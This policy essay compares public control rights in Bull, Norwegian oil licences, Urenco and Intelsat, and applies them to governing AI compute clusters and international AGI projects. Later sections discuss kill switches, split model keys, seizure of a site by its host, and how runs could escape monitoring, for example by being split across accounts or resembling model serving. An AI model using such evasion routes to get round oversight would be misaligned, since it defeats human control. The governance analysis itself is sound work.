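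According to Atos' *Bull SA issues preferred share to the French State* (2024), the preferred share gave the French state seats on Bull's governing bodies, at first without votes, and a right of prior approval to protect sensitive activities. The state could also buy those activities if an outsider acquired 10% of Atos or Bull, or any further multiple of 10%, and the parties could not agree on how to protect national interests.

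The prior approval requirement and 10% threshold resemble those in the Elf decree, but France would have had a better defence this time. The rights protected specified activities, and the treaties give member states extra freedom to protect essential security interests connected with military equipment. The security argument is stronger for computers used in nuclear weapons simulations than for ordinary AI servers.

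The special share could keep out an unwelcome buyer, but it could not repair Atos's finances or give Bull an owner with money to invest, so the state offered to buy Bull. Finance minister Eric Lombard said in June 2025 that the state had a responsibility to ensure the continuity of the country's most strategic industrial capabilities (Fortune, 2025). The purchase closed on 31 March 2026 and made the state Bull's only shareholder. The price is up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on conditions being met later (Atos Group, 2026).

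Full state ownership avoids most of the legal problems with golden shares, because the EU treaties let member states own companies and Bull has no private shareholders whom a veto could deter. The state can choose Bull's managers and set its strategy without proving a threat to society, although EU state aid rules still limit how it can support the company. The state also bears all the financial risk of a business with about €720 million in annual revenue and more than 3,000 staff.

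In August, after the purchase, Bull was chosen to build an AI supercomputer in Finland for €387.8 million (Boursorama's *Supercalculateur* (2026)). In October it opened a new building at its factory in Angers and announced that it had doubled production capacity (Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026)). Bull (2026) calls the factory the only supercomputer factory in Europe.

Owning Bull does not give the French state control over the machines Bull sells. It does not, for example, let the state decide who uses JUPITER, the supercomputer Bull supplied to EuroHPC JU. Bull also depends on foreign suppliers. Its Angers factory, which is undergoing an €80 million modernisation, builds AI servers with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors (Leroy, 2026, *Bull fabrique les supercalculateurs qui feront tourner l’IA de demain*).

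## State participation in Norwegian oil licences and in Urenco

European courts have rejected most of the golden shares they examined, but some states have kept other special rights in commercial ventures for decades. Norway takes a share in many oil and gas licences alongside companies and can oppose a narrow class of the partners' decisions. At Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, three governments must agree to any change of ownership. Both arrangements are old enough to show which public rights survive changes of government, owner and market, while the AI clusters are still too new.

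### How a Norwegian licence group works

The Norwegian state owns the oil and gas under its seabed, and companies need a production licence to extract them. The government often grants a licence to several companies jointly. The petroleum law (Norwegian Offshore Directorate, *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities*, 1996) lets the government require these companies to sign an agreement whose contents it specifies.

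Each member of the resulting group owns a percentage of the licence, pays that percentage of the costs and receives that percentage of the oil. The group is not a company and has no shares. The operator, usually one of the members, runs the daily work. Under the government's standard contract, Norwegian Petroleum's *Agreement Concerning Petroleum Activities*, the operator should neither profit nor lose from this role, so, like the other members, it earns its money from its share of the oil.

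A management committee with one representative from each member supervises the operator and can give it instructions. A proposal passes if enough members vote for it and together they hold a large enough percentage of the licence. Both thresholds vary by licence. Giving up the licence, or part of its area, requires a unanimous vote.

Members also have strong information rights. The operator must send them technical data, cost estimates and its correspondence with the authorities without being asked, and its choice of software must not limit their access.

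### The state as a paying partner

Norway introduced state participation in 1972, according to Legal 500. At first the state took part through its oil company Statoil, now called Equinor. Since 1985 it has also held shares of licences directly. Statoil managed these until 2001, when a new state-owned company, Petoro, took over. According to its *Mandate and Core Responsibilities*, Petoro operates no fields but takes part in licence groups from exploration to production. It also monitors how Equinor sells the state's oil.

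Petoro pays its share of the costs like any other member. Parliament funds its part of each investment, the state is directly liable for its debts, and creditors cannot put it into bankruptcy, so the other members know that it will pay. They cannot dilute it by issuing new shares. Unlike the region in the invented example, Norway keeps its percentage because it pays a fifth of the costs wherever it owns a fifth of the licence, even when a field performs worse than expected.

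The state also partly separates its roles as owner and regulator. The trade ministry manages the state's ownership of Petoro and Equinor, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *State organisation of petroleum activities*, while the energy ministry oversees the licences. Both ministers sit in the same cabinet, but the official who approves a drilling plan does not also manage the state's shares. In the US, the Commerce Department can have both roles when it deals with Intel and its competitors.

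### What Petoro may oppose

The European Union's *Directive 94/22/EC* (1994) limits what a state can do as a member of a licence group. Norway is outside the EU but applies the directive through the European Economic Area. Article 6(3) lets the state's representative vote in proportion to its share, under three restrictions:

- it may neither vote on the choice of suppliers nor receive information about it;
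- it may not form a majority with other public bodies on any other decision;
- it must vote on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory principles, and may not prevent the group from managing the field on normal commercial principles.

The same article lets the state veto a decision that would breach the licence's conditions on depletion policy (how fast and how fully the group extracts the oil) or on the state's financial interests. Officials must base the veto on a condition in the licence, which the companies could read before they accepted it. The European Court of Justice set much the same requirement for golden shares eight years later.

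Norway's standard contract sets out a procedure for this. After the committee adopts a decision, Petoro's representative can declare that it breaches such a condition, and the group may not carry it out. If nobody refers the matter to the energy ministry within four weeks, the group may proceed. The clause sets no deadline for the ministry's answer. Petoro's board must also put the matter to its shareholders' meeting, where the state is the only shareholder, so a junior representative cannot hold up a field for long without political support.

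These rules have changed little. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Regulations to Act relating to petroleum activities* (1997) apply the directive's limits to every licence granted after 1 September 1995. A 2010 model contract published by the Norwegian government contains the veto in almost the same words as the current one.

### Three votes in an invented licence

For example, a decision in a licence with four members might need the support of at least two members who together hold at least 50% of the votes. When the group chooses suppliers, the standard contract distributes Petoro's votes among the other members in proportion to their shares.

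| Member | Ordinary votes | Votes on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Private operator | 35% | 43.75% |
| Equinor | 33% | 41.25% |
| Petoro | 20% | None |
| Small private company | 12% | 15% |

The operator proposes to extract the oil faster, which brings revenue forward but leaves more oil in the ground. Equinor agrees, and the proposal passes with 68% of the vote. Petoro can suspend the decision and go to the ministry if the plan would breach a production condition in the licence, but not just because it thinks the plan is a poor investment.

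Next, Petoro and Equinor want to build a second platform, and the two private members object. The state owns Petoro and most of Equinor, and together the two companies hold 53% and meet both thresholds. But under an optional clause in the standard contract, they also need the support of at least one private member. They can still block any proposal from the private members, who hold only 47%.

Finally, Equinor and the small company want to hire a particular drilling contractor. Their 45% of the ordinary votes would not be enough, but they have 56.25% of the votes on suppliers, so they win. Petoro pays a fifth of the contractor's bill without having seen the competing offers.

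The restriction on suppliers makes it harder for a state to steer contracts to its own industry. The quota for Korean chips in South Korea's first plan would have broken such a rule. In a compute cluster, however, the choice of supplier can also affect security, because a supplier may be able to withhold repairs or software updates. A government that copied the Norwegian contract word for word would have no say in that choice.

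### Why a narrow veto is enough for Norway

Petoro needs only a narrow veto because the ministry has much broader powers outside the group. Under the petroleum law, the members may not start building until the ministry has approved their development plan, unless it makes an exception. Anyone transferring a share of the licence or buying control of a member company also needs its approval. The ministry can replace the operator or halt work for particular reasons, and can impose daily fines on a company that ignores its orders. After serious or repeated violations, the government can revoke the licence.

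The members also cannot negotiate the veto away among themselves, because the ministry must approve every change to their agreement. They do not bargain over the licence at the start either. Legal 500 describes it as a standard document of five to seven pages in which little varies except the names, the shares and the operator. Grondalen and Lower's *License Terms on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* describes the authorities' practice of attaching conditions as "long and firm". A company that wants Norwegian oil accepts the same terms as its competitors, whereas South Korea had to negotiate with its only bidder.

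The veto's longevity is weaker evidence that it protects the public well. Norway has so many other powers that it may seldom need the veto, and companies have little reason to oppose a right that seldom affects them.

### Urenco and the Treaty of Almelo

Urenco enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that raise the proportion of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most reactors need. Reactor fuel is usually less than 5% uranium-235 and nuclear weapons need about 90%, but the same technology can enrich uranium for either. In this respect, centrifuges resemble AI processors more closely than oil platforms do.

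Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop centrifuges together in a treaty signed in Almelo, in the Netherlands, on 4 March 1970. The treaty, which the UK government published as *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each country, or a company it nominates, the right to an equal interest in the joint business. The British and Dutch governments now own a third of Urenco each, according to Urenco's *Governance*, and the German energy companies RWE and E.ON share the remaining third.

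The German government owns no shares, but it has as much say as the other two on the Joint Committee, which supervises Urenco from outside. Each government has one representative with one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The company needs the committee's agreement on:

- safeguards, meaning the inspections and records that verify peaceful use;
- the classification of secret information and the procedures that protect it;
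- transfers of technology, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries;
- the ownership and founding documents of the joint companies, and any changes to them;
- the location of major plants.

The committee can issue binding directives to the company but has no role in daily operations. In the early years it also approved contract clauses with major financial implications. That power covered only the construction of an initial amount of capacity, so the governments gave up financial control once the business was established but kept control over security.

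The treaty also bars the joint companies from producing weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. Inspectors check compliance under European and international nuclear agreements.

Since the treaty's tenth year, any government has been able to leave it with one year's notice. But the weapons ban, the safeguards and the secrecy rules stay in force until the governments agree on replacements. By contrast, the public side's detailed powers over the EU's gigafactories will probably expire with the framework contract.

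The governments have also extended the conditions as the technology spread. They signed a treaty with the United States in 1992, before Urenco could share secret information with a new plant there, and another with France in 2005, when a French company bought into Urenco's centrifuge business.

### The attempted sale

In April 2013 the British government announced that it would go ahead with plans to sell some or all of its one-third stake in Urenco (Reuters, *UK says to proceed with plans to sell Urenco stake*). RWE and E.ON also wanted to sell. The government acknowledged in its announcement, *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer*, that all the shareholders and the German government would have to agree to any change.

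In 2012 the Dutch government wanted to keep Urenco's existing owners on security grounds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), but in May 2013 it agreed to sell its shares on conditions. The Dutch government's *Government wishes to sell shares in Urenco* (2013) explains the change. The Netherlands and Britain could supervise the company effectively because together they owned most of it, and that public majority would disappear if the other owners sold to private buyers. The Dutch government evidently did not think its treaty veto alone gave it enough control.

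Germany would approve new shareholders only after the parties created a legal framework to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and protect the technology, according to a chronology by the WISE Uranium Project, an anti-nuclear group. The owners negotiated for years over a new structure, but the talks collapsed in November 2016 because RWE and E.ON, the owners most eager to leave, rejected the resulting proposal. They said it would reduce Urenco's value and make a sale almost impossible, according to FinanzNachrichten's *Umbau scheitert an RWE und E.ON*.

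Because the governments had to agree unanimously, any of them could insist that the new structure protect the technology more securely, which would reduce what a buyer would pay for the shares. The sale could therefore stall without any government vetoing a particular buyer.

Ten years later RWE and E.ON still own their third of Urenco. In November 2026 Reuters, citing two newspapers, reported that the German government planned to buy it (Käckenhoff and Hansen, *Medien*, 2026). The draft budget for 2027 included a new item of €4 billion for stakes in energy companies. The government declined to comment, but sources in parliament confirmed the plan, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/Berichte* (2026). Germany has closed its nuclear power stations, so the stake no longer has strategic value for the two companies.

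The treaty kept unsuitable buyers out for more than a decade, but no suitable buyer emerged. Investors in a compute cluster would find such a wait much harder to accept because their processors would be almost worthless by the end. A public body that wants a veto over new owners might have to offer something in return, such as a promise to buy the shares at an independent valuation if it refuses two buyers in a row.

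### Fuel for British submarines

The usage condition came under pressure in 2026. On 29 June, Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help restore a supply of reactor fuel for defence, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British nuclear submarines run on highly enriched uranium. Britain stopped making it in 1962 and has since relied on American supplies, according to Dagens PS's *Tyskland kan köpa uranjätte för 44 miljarder*.

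The treaty bans weapons-grade uranium for weapons and other explosives, but not for submarine reactors. The German government told parliament that the British plans were consistent with the treaty and that Britain did not intend to use uranium enriched in Germany. The Dutch government consented. According to *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, an article in the left-wing German newspaper junge Welt, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen argued that the government had to consent because the treaty covered the request. Laka, a Dutch foundation critical of nuclear power, disputes that the government had no choice and accuses Berendsen of abandoning the separation between civil and military uses.

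A condition written in 1970 still binds the company, but it does not cover a military use that many people would expect it to. A narrow ban is easier for governments to agree on and to keep. Rules for a compute cluster could leave the same gap, since a ban on training models that help design weapons would not cover a model that selects bombing targets. The parties could close such gaps by naming the permitted military uses, if any, and requiring unanimous consent for all others.

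### A veto inside the venture or outside it

| | Norway | Urenco |
|---|---|---|
| Who can object | Petoro or the state | Each of the three governments |
| Where | Inside the licence group | In a committee outside the company |
| Subjects | Breaches of licence conditions on production and state finances | Safeguards, secrecy, exports, ownership and plant locations |
| If nobody responds | The decision goes ahead | The decision cannot go ahead |
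| What the state must own | A share of the licence | Nothing |
| Who can change the right | Norway, within European law | All three governments together |

Petoro's seat gives it better information, because it receives the operator's data and hears the arguments, and it can try to change a proposal before the vote. Because it also pays for delays, it has reason not to obstruct sensible projects. But a paying partner gains from whatever raises profits. If the main danger of a cluster is a profitable customer with a harmful purpose, a public body that shares the revenue may be slow to object.

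The Joint Committee has no revenue to protect, although two of its three member governments do, as shareholders. Its unanimity rule mainly protects the governments from one another. Neither Britain nor a future German government can send centrifuges abroad without the consent of the other two governments, whoever owns the shares. A single country that hosts its own cluster does not need such a rule, but countries that share a cluster might.

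The contract for an EU gigafactory could require the same unanimity in its public governance body. Unanimity is workable for a few large decisions a year, but not for approving the new customers that a commercial cluster signs every week. It is also harder to reach as membership grows, and larger bodies such as the satellite organisation Intelsat have used weighted votes instead.

### Where the comparison with compute fails

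Oil fields and enrichment plants keep their value for decades. A Norwegian licence initially lasts up to ten years, and members who have met their obligations can usually demand up to 30 more. Urenco's *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026) reports an order book of €27.3 billion, about 21 years of sales at the rate of the first half of 2026. AI processors last only a few years. A processor left idle for four weeks by a dispute permanently loses about 2% of a four-year life, whereas oil left in the ground during a dispute is still there afterwards.

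The short life of processors also makes a Norwegian-style partnership expensive. If a cluster needs €4 billion of new processors every four years, a state with a 20% share must pay €800 million each time to keep its share. Parliament might fund the first generation of processors but refuse to fund the second.

The output of the oil licences and Urenco is much easier to check than that of a compute cluster. An oil company can meter each barrel, and nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the plant's records. A cluster's operator can count processor-hours, but the count does not show what they were used for. The cluster may use the same machines and roughly the same electricity to train a model for drug discovery or one for designing pathogens, and the operator can switch between them overnight. To make bomb material in a civil enrichment plant,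 the owner would have to divert uranium or reconnect the centrifuges, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of noticing either.

The states in the older ventures also control something the companies continue to need. Norway owns the oil, and the three Almelo governments control the release of secret centrifuge technology. Most countries that host compute clusters provide land and power, which a developer can often find elsewhere for its next site. The United States is closer to the Almelo governments' position because it controls exports of the chips, although it exercises that control alone.

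Some of the Norwegian design could still work for a cluster if decisions were made much faster. Norwegian management committees normally meet every three months, with ten working days' notice, and a training run can start and finish between two meetings. A cluster's licence could, for example, reserve 15% of capacity for hospitals and forbid training runs above a certain size without a safety test. The operator would automatically send job records to the public partner, as Norwegian operators send well data, and customers would have to accept this in their contracts. An engineer working for the public partner could pause a job that broke either condition, after letting the customer save its progress so that it could resume from the same point. The pause would end after 48 hours unless a regulator extended it. A separate committee of governments would decide on sales of the cluster and transfers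 of processors abroad, and could take weeks to do so.

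## Intelsat and proposals for an internationally owned AI cluster

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, gave its members votes in proportion to their investment. In Urenco, by contrast, each of three governments has a veto. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI they mean AI that can match the best human experts at almost any economically valuable mental work. Several other plans would have governments share control of a large AI project, but nobody has built such a project yet.

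### Votes at Intelsat from 1964

In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies held half of its shares and the general public held the rest. The US president appointed only three of its fifteen directors.

Intelsat began in August 1964 under interim agreements, which the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces. Members owned the satellites and held votes in proportion to their share of the estimated $200 million cost. Comsat had 61.0% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The European members together had 30.5%. Forethought gives Comsat's share as 60.1%, probably because two digits were swapped. With 60.1%, Comsat could have fallen below half as new members joined,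 but the same report puts its guaranteed minimum at 50.5%.

Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen subjects, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5% of the votes. For certain decisions about the first global system, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within sixty days.

Suppose Comsat wanted to award a $10 million contract for the first global system.

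| Votes in favour | Total | First 60 days (73.5% needed) | After 60 days (69.5% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comsat and Britain | 69.4% | Fails | Fails |
| Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5% | Fails | Passes |
| Comsat, Britain and France | 75.5% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except Comsat | 39.0% | Fails | Fails |

Comsat therefore had a veto, but it always needed the support of at least two partners to make an important decision. The Europeans could delay the contract for sixty days by voting together, but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan supported Comsat.

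The Europeans' position could also weaken as Intelsat grew. The agreements allowed new members to take up to 17% of the votes, which would have reduced Comsat to 50.6% and the Europeans to 25.3%. Comsat could then have obtained the extra 12.5% it needed entirely from the new members.

In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, so the voting rules probably mattered most as a guide to what Comsat could propose. But the list of fourteen left out an important power, the approval of individual ground stations. A station could use the satellites only if Intelsat's governing committee approved it. The general standards for approval needed the larger majority, but Comsat had enough votes to approve or refuse an individual station without other members' support.

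### Why the United States accepted less control in 1973

The interim agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones. American negotiators expected their technological lead to shrink, so they accepted a weaker position later in exchange for a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. They cared most about the type of satellite. The US government wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator and could serve developing countries with cheaper ground stations. By the time the permanent agreements took effect, Intelsat had chosen that design and achieved global coverage.

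The members had aimed to have permanent agreements in force by January 1970, but the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) gives the date as 12 February 1973. The interim terms continued until then, which gave Comsat three more years of control.

Under the new agreement, each member's investment was based on its use of the satellites, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the Board of Governors. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979. An assembly in which every country had one vote considered general policy but could only make recommendations on it to the Board.

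An important Board decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. An American governor with 40% of the votes could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but needed three other governors to block the second route as well. The United States therefore kept a strong position but lost its automatic veto.

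Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It later faced competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Three plans for a shared AI project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most exclusive version, a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility. Its members would ban training runs elsewhere that used more than about 10²⁴ floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP).

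According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Annual Report 2025*, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, floated the idea of a "CERN for AI" in 2024. The name refers to the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Building CERN for AI* that the project would need €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The EU would run it with its member states and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, and companies would have only an advisory role. Private developers could still train their own models.

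The EU's gigafactories differ from a CERN for AI, whose board would decide which large models to build and release. The gigafactories' public governance bodies can refuse some foreign customers. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the pan-European research centre that Europe needs.

MacAskill and Hadshar left membership and voting shares open in 2025. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill fills in the details and drafts a treaty, though he expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI.

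| Decision | MAGIC | CERN for AI | MacAskill's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Open to all countries | Expansion may need supermajorities of both the members and the founders | Open to those who invest and follow the rules, unless a supermajority excludes them |
| Location | A neutral country, such as Singapore | Computing hubs in member countries | Half of the computing in the US, half in other founding countries |
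| Large training runs | Only at the consortium's facility | The board approves major increases in scale | Members need the project's approval above 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Release of a model | Only after safety checks | The board approves | Supermajority |

The MAGIC paper has no voting rule, so it does not settle who could veto a training run inside the facility. The CERN for AI board would have one representative per country and weight votes partly by investment, with a supermajority required for major decisions. The founding governments would have to negotiate the exact thresholds, which would determine whether a large contributor such as Germany could block a model alone.

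### What the American majority could decide

MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision. Major decisions would include releasing a model, choosing the company that develops it and setting limits on the values that developers train into it. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States could block any of them alone. To pass one, it would need at least five other founders and about 15% more of the votes. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so unless they all agreed, the United States would also need votes from countries that joined later.

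But the draft treaty omits the requirement for support from two-thirds of the founders, which could let the United States take every major decision alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the 23% available to later members, and the 10% reserved for countries that follow the rules also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78%. That would be enough to decide alone unless the treaty counted votes as a proportion of all shares.

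The rules on membership would limit the United States more. The plan invites China to join, and keeping out a willing applicant is a major decision. The United States could therefore veto China's exclusion but could not exclude China on its own.

The list of major decisions does not include approving members' own training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The United States could apparently approve such a run by an American company and refuse one by a Japanese company, much as Comsat could decide on individual ground stations. Smaller founders should want these approvals on the list, because they determine whether the project has a monopoly.

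America's allies might get better terms because the United States depends on them. In the 1960s the United States could build the satellites without European technology, but advanced AI chips require Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. MacAskill nevertheless leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join.

### Consent to training runs without joint ownership

Several parties can control a training run even if only one of them owns the machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) calls this "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a computer that starts a program only after several people have entered their passwords. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) applies the idea to large training runs, which would need digital approval from several parties. This approval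 would not give those parties a say over who owned the cluster or where it was located.

The parties need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the details may include trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest further research on zero-knowledge proofs, mathematical methods that let a developer prove a claim about a run without revealing the underlying data. A developer might prove, for instance, that a run stayed below an agreed size, but deciding whether the finished model could help someone build a weapon would require other evidence.

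*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which countries hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them. A key works like prior consent, because nothing runs if its holder does not respond. MacAskill's plan instead gives the leaders of all founding countries access to kill switches, which work only if somebody acts in time. If each leader could use the switch alone, New Zealand could stop a data centre despite having very few votes.

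These plans depend on tools such as meters built into chips and hardware that enforces limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that these tools do not yet exist in a form reliable enough for governance.

### The safety argument for joint ownership

The argument that joint ownership would make AI development safer has five premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if its developers lose control of it or someone misuses it.
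2. Competition makes developers take more risks, because anyone who pauses to test a model may fall behind.
3. A joint project could gain a large lead or prevent others from competing, so it could afford to pause.
4. Its members would pause when a model looked dangerous.
5. Shared control would stop any single government from using the finished AI to dominate the others.

The third premise depends on how far ahead the project is and how well its members can enforce a ban. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A joint project with the same lead could pause for at most that long before a Chinese developer caught up, unless China joined or also paused. MacAskill thinks even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. To extend the lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. Dangerous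 systems might therefore arrive sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for more control over them.

A ban on outside training would be easier to enforce while powerful models need huge clusters, which are hard to hide. But developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of ability, and some specialised models already need little. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, under a tenth of the MAGIC limit. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time, which would catch a greater number of dangerous models but also a greater amount of harmless research.

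The voting rules do not guarantee the fourth premise. When votes follow investment, the members with the most power also earn the most from releasing a model. They might veto a safe model to protect a domestic industry, or approve a risky one because they need the revenue. The MAGIC plan deals with this better by making a halt the default. The consortium would first build safe versions of models that already exist and move on to more capable ones only after proving them safe. The CERN for AI plan relies on independent experts to advise the board, but politicians could ignore their advice.

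For the fifth premise, MacAskill argues that countries in a coalition will demand checks because each fears losing power to the others. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, so most members should resist a leader who does. The argument is plausible as long as the other members can enforce the checks against the country that holds the machines.

A treaty could slow the race without any joint ownership. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. Both countries would verify that others comply. A jointly owned project would also give members a share of the profits, which would give them a reason to stay. It could place their staff inside the facility, where a dangerous run would be harder to conceal. But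 the profits would also give every member a reason to keep developing AI, which a ban would not.

### If outsiders keep racing

Critics worry that a project with many vetoes would move slowly while its competitors ignored the rules. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that vetoes can delay progress towards the very goals they are meant to protect. Intelsat's sixty-day rule would help only a little, because sixty days is more than a quarter of a seven-month lead. A shared AI project would need to settle disputes within days, or let safe work continue while members argued about the rest.

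MacAskill proposes making most decisions by simple majority and giving outside countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to some of the project's models and a share of its equity. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The reward may be too small for a major power. Half of the 10% equity reserve would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population, so China would get roughly 0.9% of the equity if every country qualified. China might prefer to build its own system, although it could buy more shares if it joined.

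*Taking control* (2023), a follow-up to the MAGIC paper, relies on a global cap on computing to prevent a race. The cap would work if every capable country took part, but those that expect to win the race have the least reason to join.

### If the host seizes the site

A satellite in orbit has no host country, and Intelsat's members could own the ground stations on their territory. An AI cluster, by contrast, sits inside a country whose police or army could take it over. To guard against this, MacAskill's plan would place half of the computing outside the United States, give the founders kill switches, and give each founder part of the encrypted model. If the technology allows it, at least six of the nine founders would have to agree to decrypt the model.

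The split would protect a model in storage better than one in use. Processors must use the model's actual numbers, so a host that took over a running site might be able to copy them unless the chips had strong protection. The host could also disconnect the kill switches if it acted quickly enough. Even if the switches worked, the host would keep the buildings and processors and could use them to train a new model. A hacker who gained control of a switch might also be able to halt the project.

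A neutral host such as Singapore would have less military power to exploit a stolen model, but would also be less able to resist a powerful member that wanted to seize the site. Using sites in several countries would limit what any one host could take, though it would also give spies more places to attack.

### If the project becomes too powerful

Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing could help governments suppress dissent or entrench inequality. This danger is greatest in the plans designed to provide the most safety, because they rely on a monopoly, which would allow a project to pause development but leave users and governments with no other supplier. A CERN for AI would concentrate much less power because private companies could still compete with it, but that competition would also prevent it from stopping an AI race.

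MacAskill wants the treaty to prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any one country or person. The plan also offers benefits to countries outside the project, but nine governments would still control a technology that could affect everyone. He acknowledges that this is unjust to most of the world's population, but considers a small group the only realistic way to get meaningful international control.

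The draft treaty would replace these terms with permanent ones within five years of the development of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. The United States gave up power at Intelsat partly because everyone expected its lead to shrink. AGI might instead increase the leading country's advantage, leaving it little reason to accept weaker terms. Other founders would be safer if the first treaty reduced the American share automatically on a fixed date rather than leaving the reduction to later negotiations.

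## What a public body can do when its rights are breached

Most public bodies with rights over a compute cluster have only legal remedies, which usually begin with a letter. MacAskill's plan for an international project would instead use kill switches and split encryption keys to stop a breach physically. The table lists nine legal remedies from mildest to most drastic. The times for the first four come from EuroHPC JU's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a model contract for the organisations that house its mid-range supercomputers. The other times are rough estimates.

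| Remedy | Who decides | How long it takes | Cost to the public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | The public body | 7 days' notice for a visit, then the audit itself | Auditors' time |
| Withheld payment | The public body | About a month | A dispute with a supplier it still needs |
| Agreed damages | The public body, or a court if the operator objects | About 50 days | Little, but the sum may be small |
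| Termination | The public body | 60 days to remedy the breach, then the time needed to leave | Loss of its access time |
| Court order | A judge | Weeks for an urgent order, often years for a judgment | Legal fees |
| Repayment of subsidy | The funder, a court or, for some aid in the EU, the Commission | Months or years | The operator may become insolvent |
| Step-in | The public body, usually with the lenders' consent | Days with preparation, months without | Running costs and responsibility for failures |
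| Licence withdrawal | The licensing authority | Days to months | Public users lose the cluster too |
| Emergency powers | Ministers, under a statute | Hours or days | Compensation, retaliation and wary investors |

### How a breach would come to light

A public body soon notices if it does not receive its access time, because its researchers complain that their jobs aren't starting. But a breach of a usage condition may leave no evidence outside the operator's records.

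Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies renting out computing power can keep records for governments, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them. These companies already have most of the information needed to determine how much computing a job has consumed and whether it looks like large-scale training or the use of a finished model, without reading the customer's data.

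The second fact can be established with simple arithmetic. If a customer uses 25,000 H100 processors, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they pass 10²⁵ operations in about 12 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more operations than that poses a systemic risk, so the operator can recognise a run of this size from the scheduler's log.

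| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bills | Who signed the contract and who pays | A front company, or the customers of a reseller |
| Scheduler logs | How many processors a job used, and for how long | The purpose of the job, or a run split between several accounts |
| Power and network readings | Whether the activity resembles training | What the model is learning |
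| Records of managed software | Which existing model the customer started from, and which versions it saved | Anything the customer does in its own encrypted software |

How much the operator can see depends on the service it sells. The gigafactory tender that EuroHPC JU published in July 2026 distinguishes direct access to the machines from managed platforms with tools for tracking experiments and registering models. A customer with direct access can bring its own software and reveal little. An operator that runs the managed tools could check far more, but its contracts and trade secrets law may forbid it from sharing the information.

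Telling training apart from use has become harder since 2024. Developers now use much more computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well. While the model generates answers, the job can look like a finished model serving customers. A customer can also adapt an existing model for a dangerous purpose with a small fraction of the computing the original training took, so a size threshold would not catch this. Meters built into the chips might eventually give better evidence, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found they were not yet reliable enough.

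A breach would probably show up as a mismatch between records. For example, a customer might declare a weather model and book 500 processors, then use 8,000 for three weeks under four accounts paid from the same bank account. This would justify asking the customer for an explanation and pausing the job if none comes, though it wouldn't prove a breach. The operator can only do that if its contract with the customer allows it.

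Annual reporting would be far too slow. The regulation adopted by the Council of the European Union requires each gigafactory to submit an audit report by 31 January on the previous year's use, so a breach in early January could go unreported for almost thirteen months. The report also covers only the EU's own access time, so the public governance body would have to learn of a commercial customer's dangerous run through its separate monitoring of users.

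### Letters, deductions and damages

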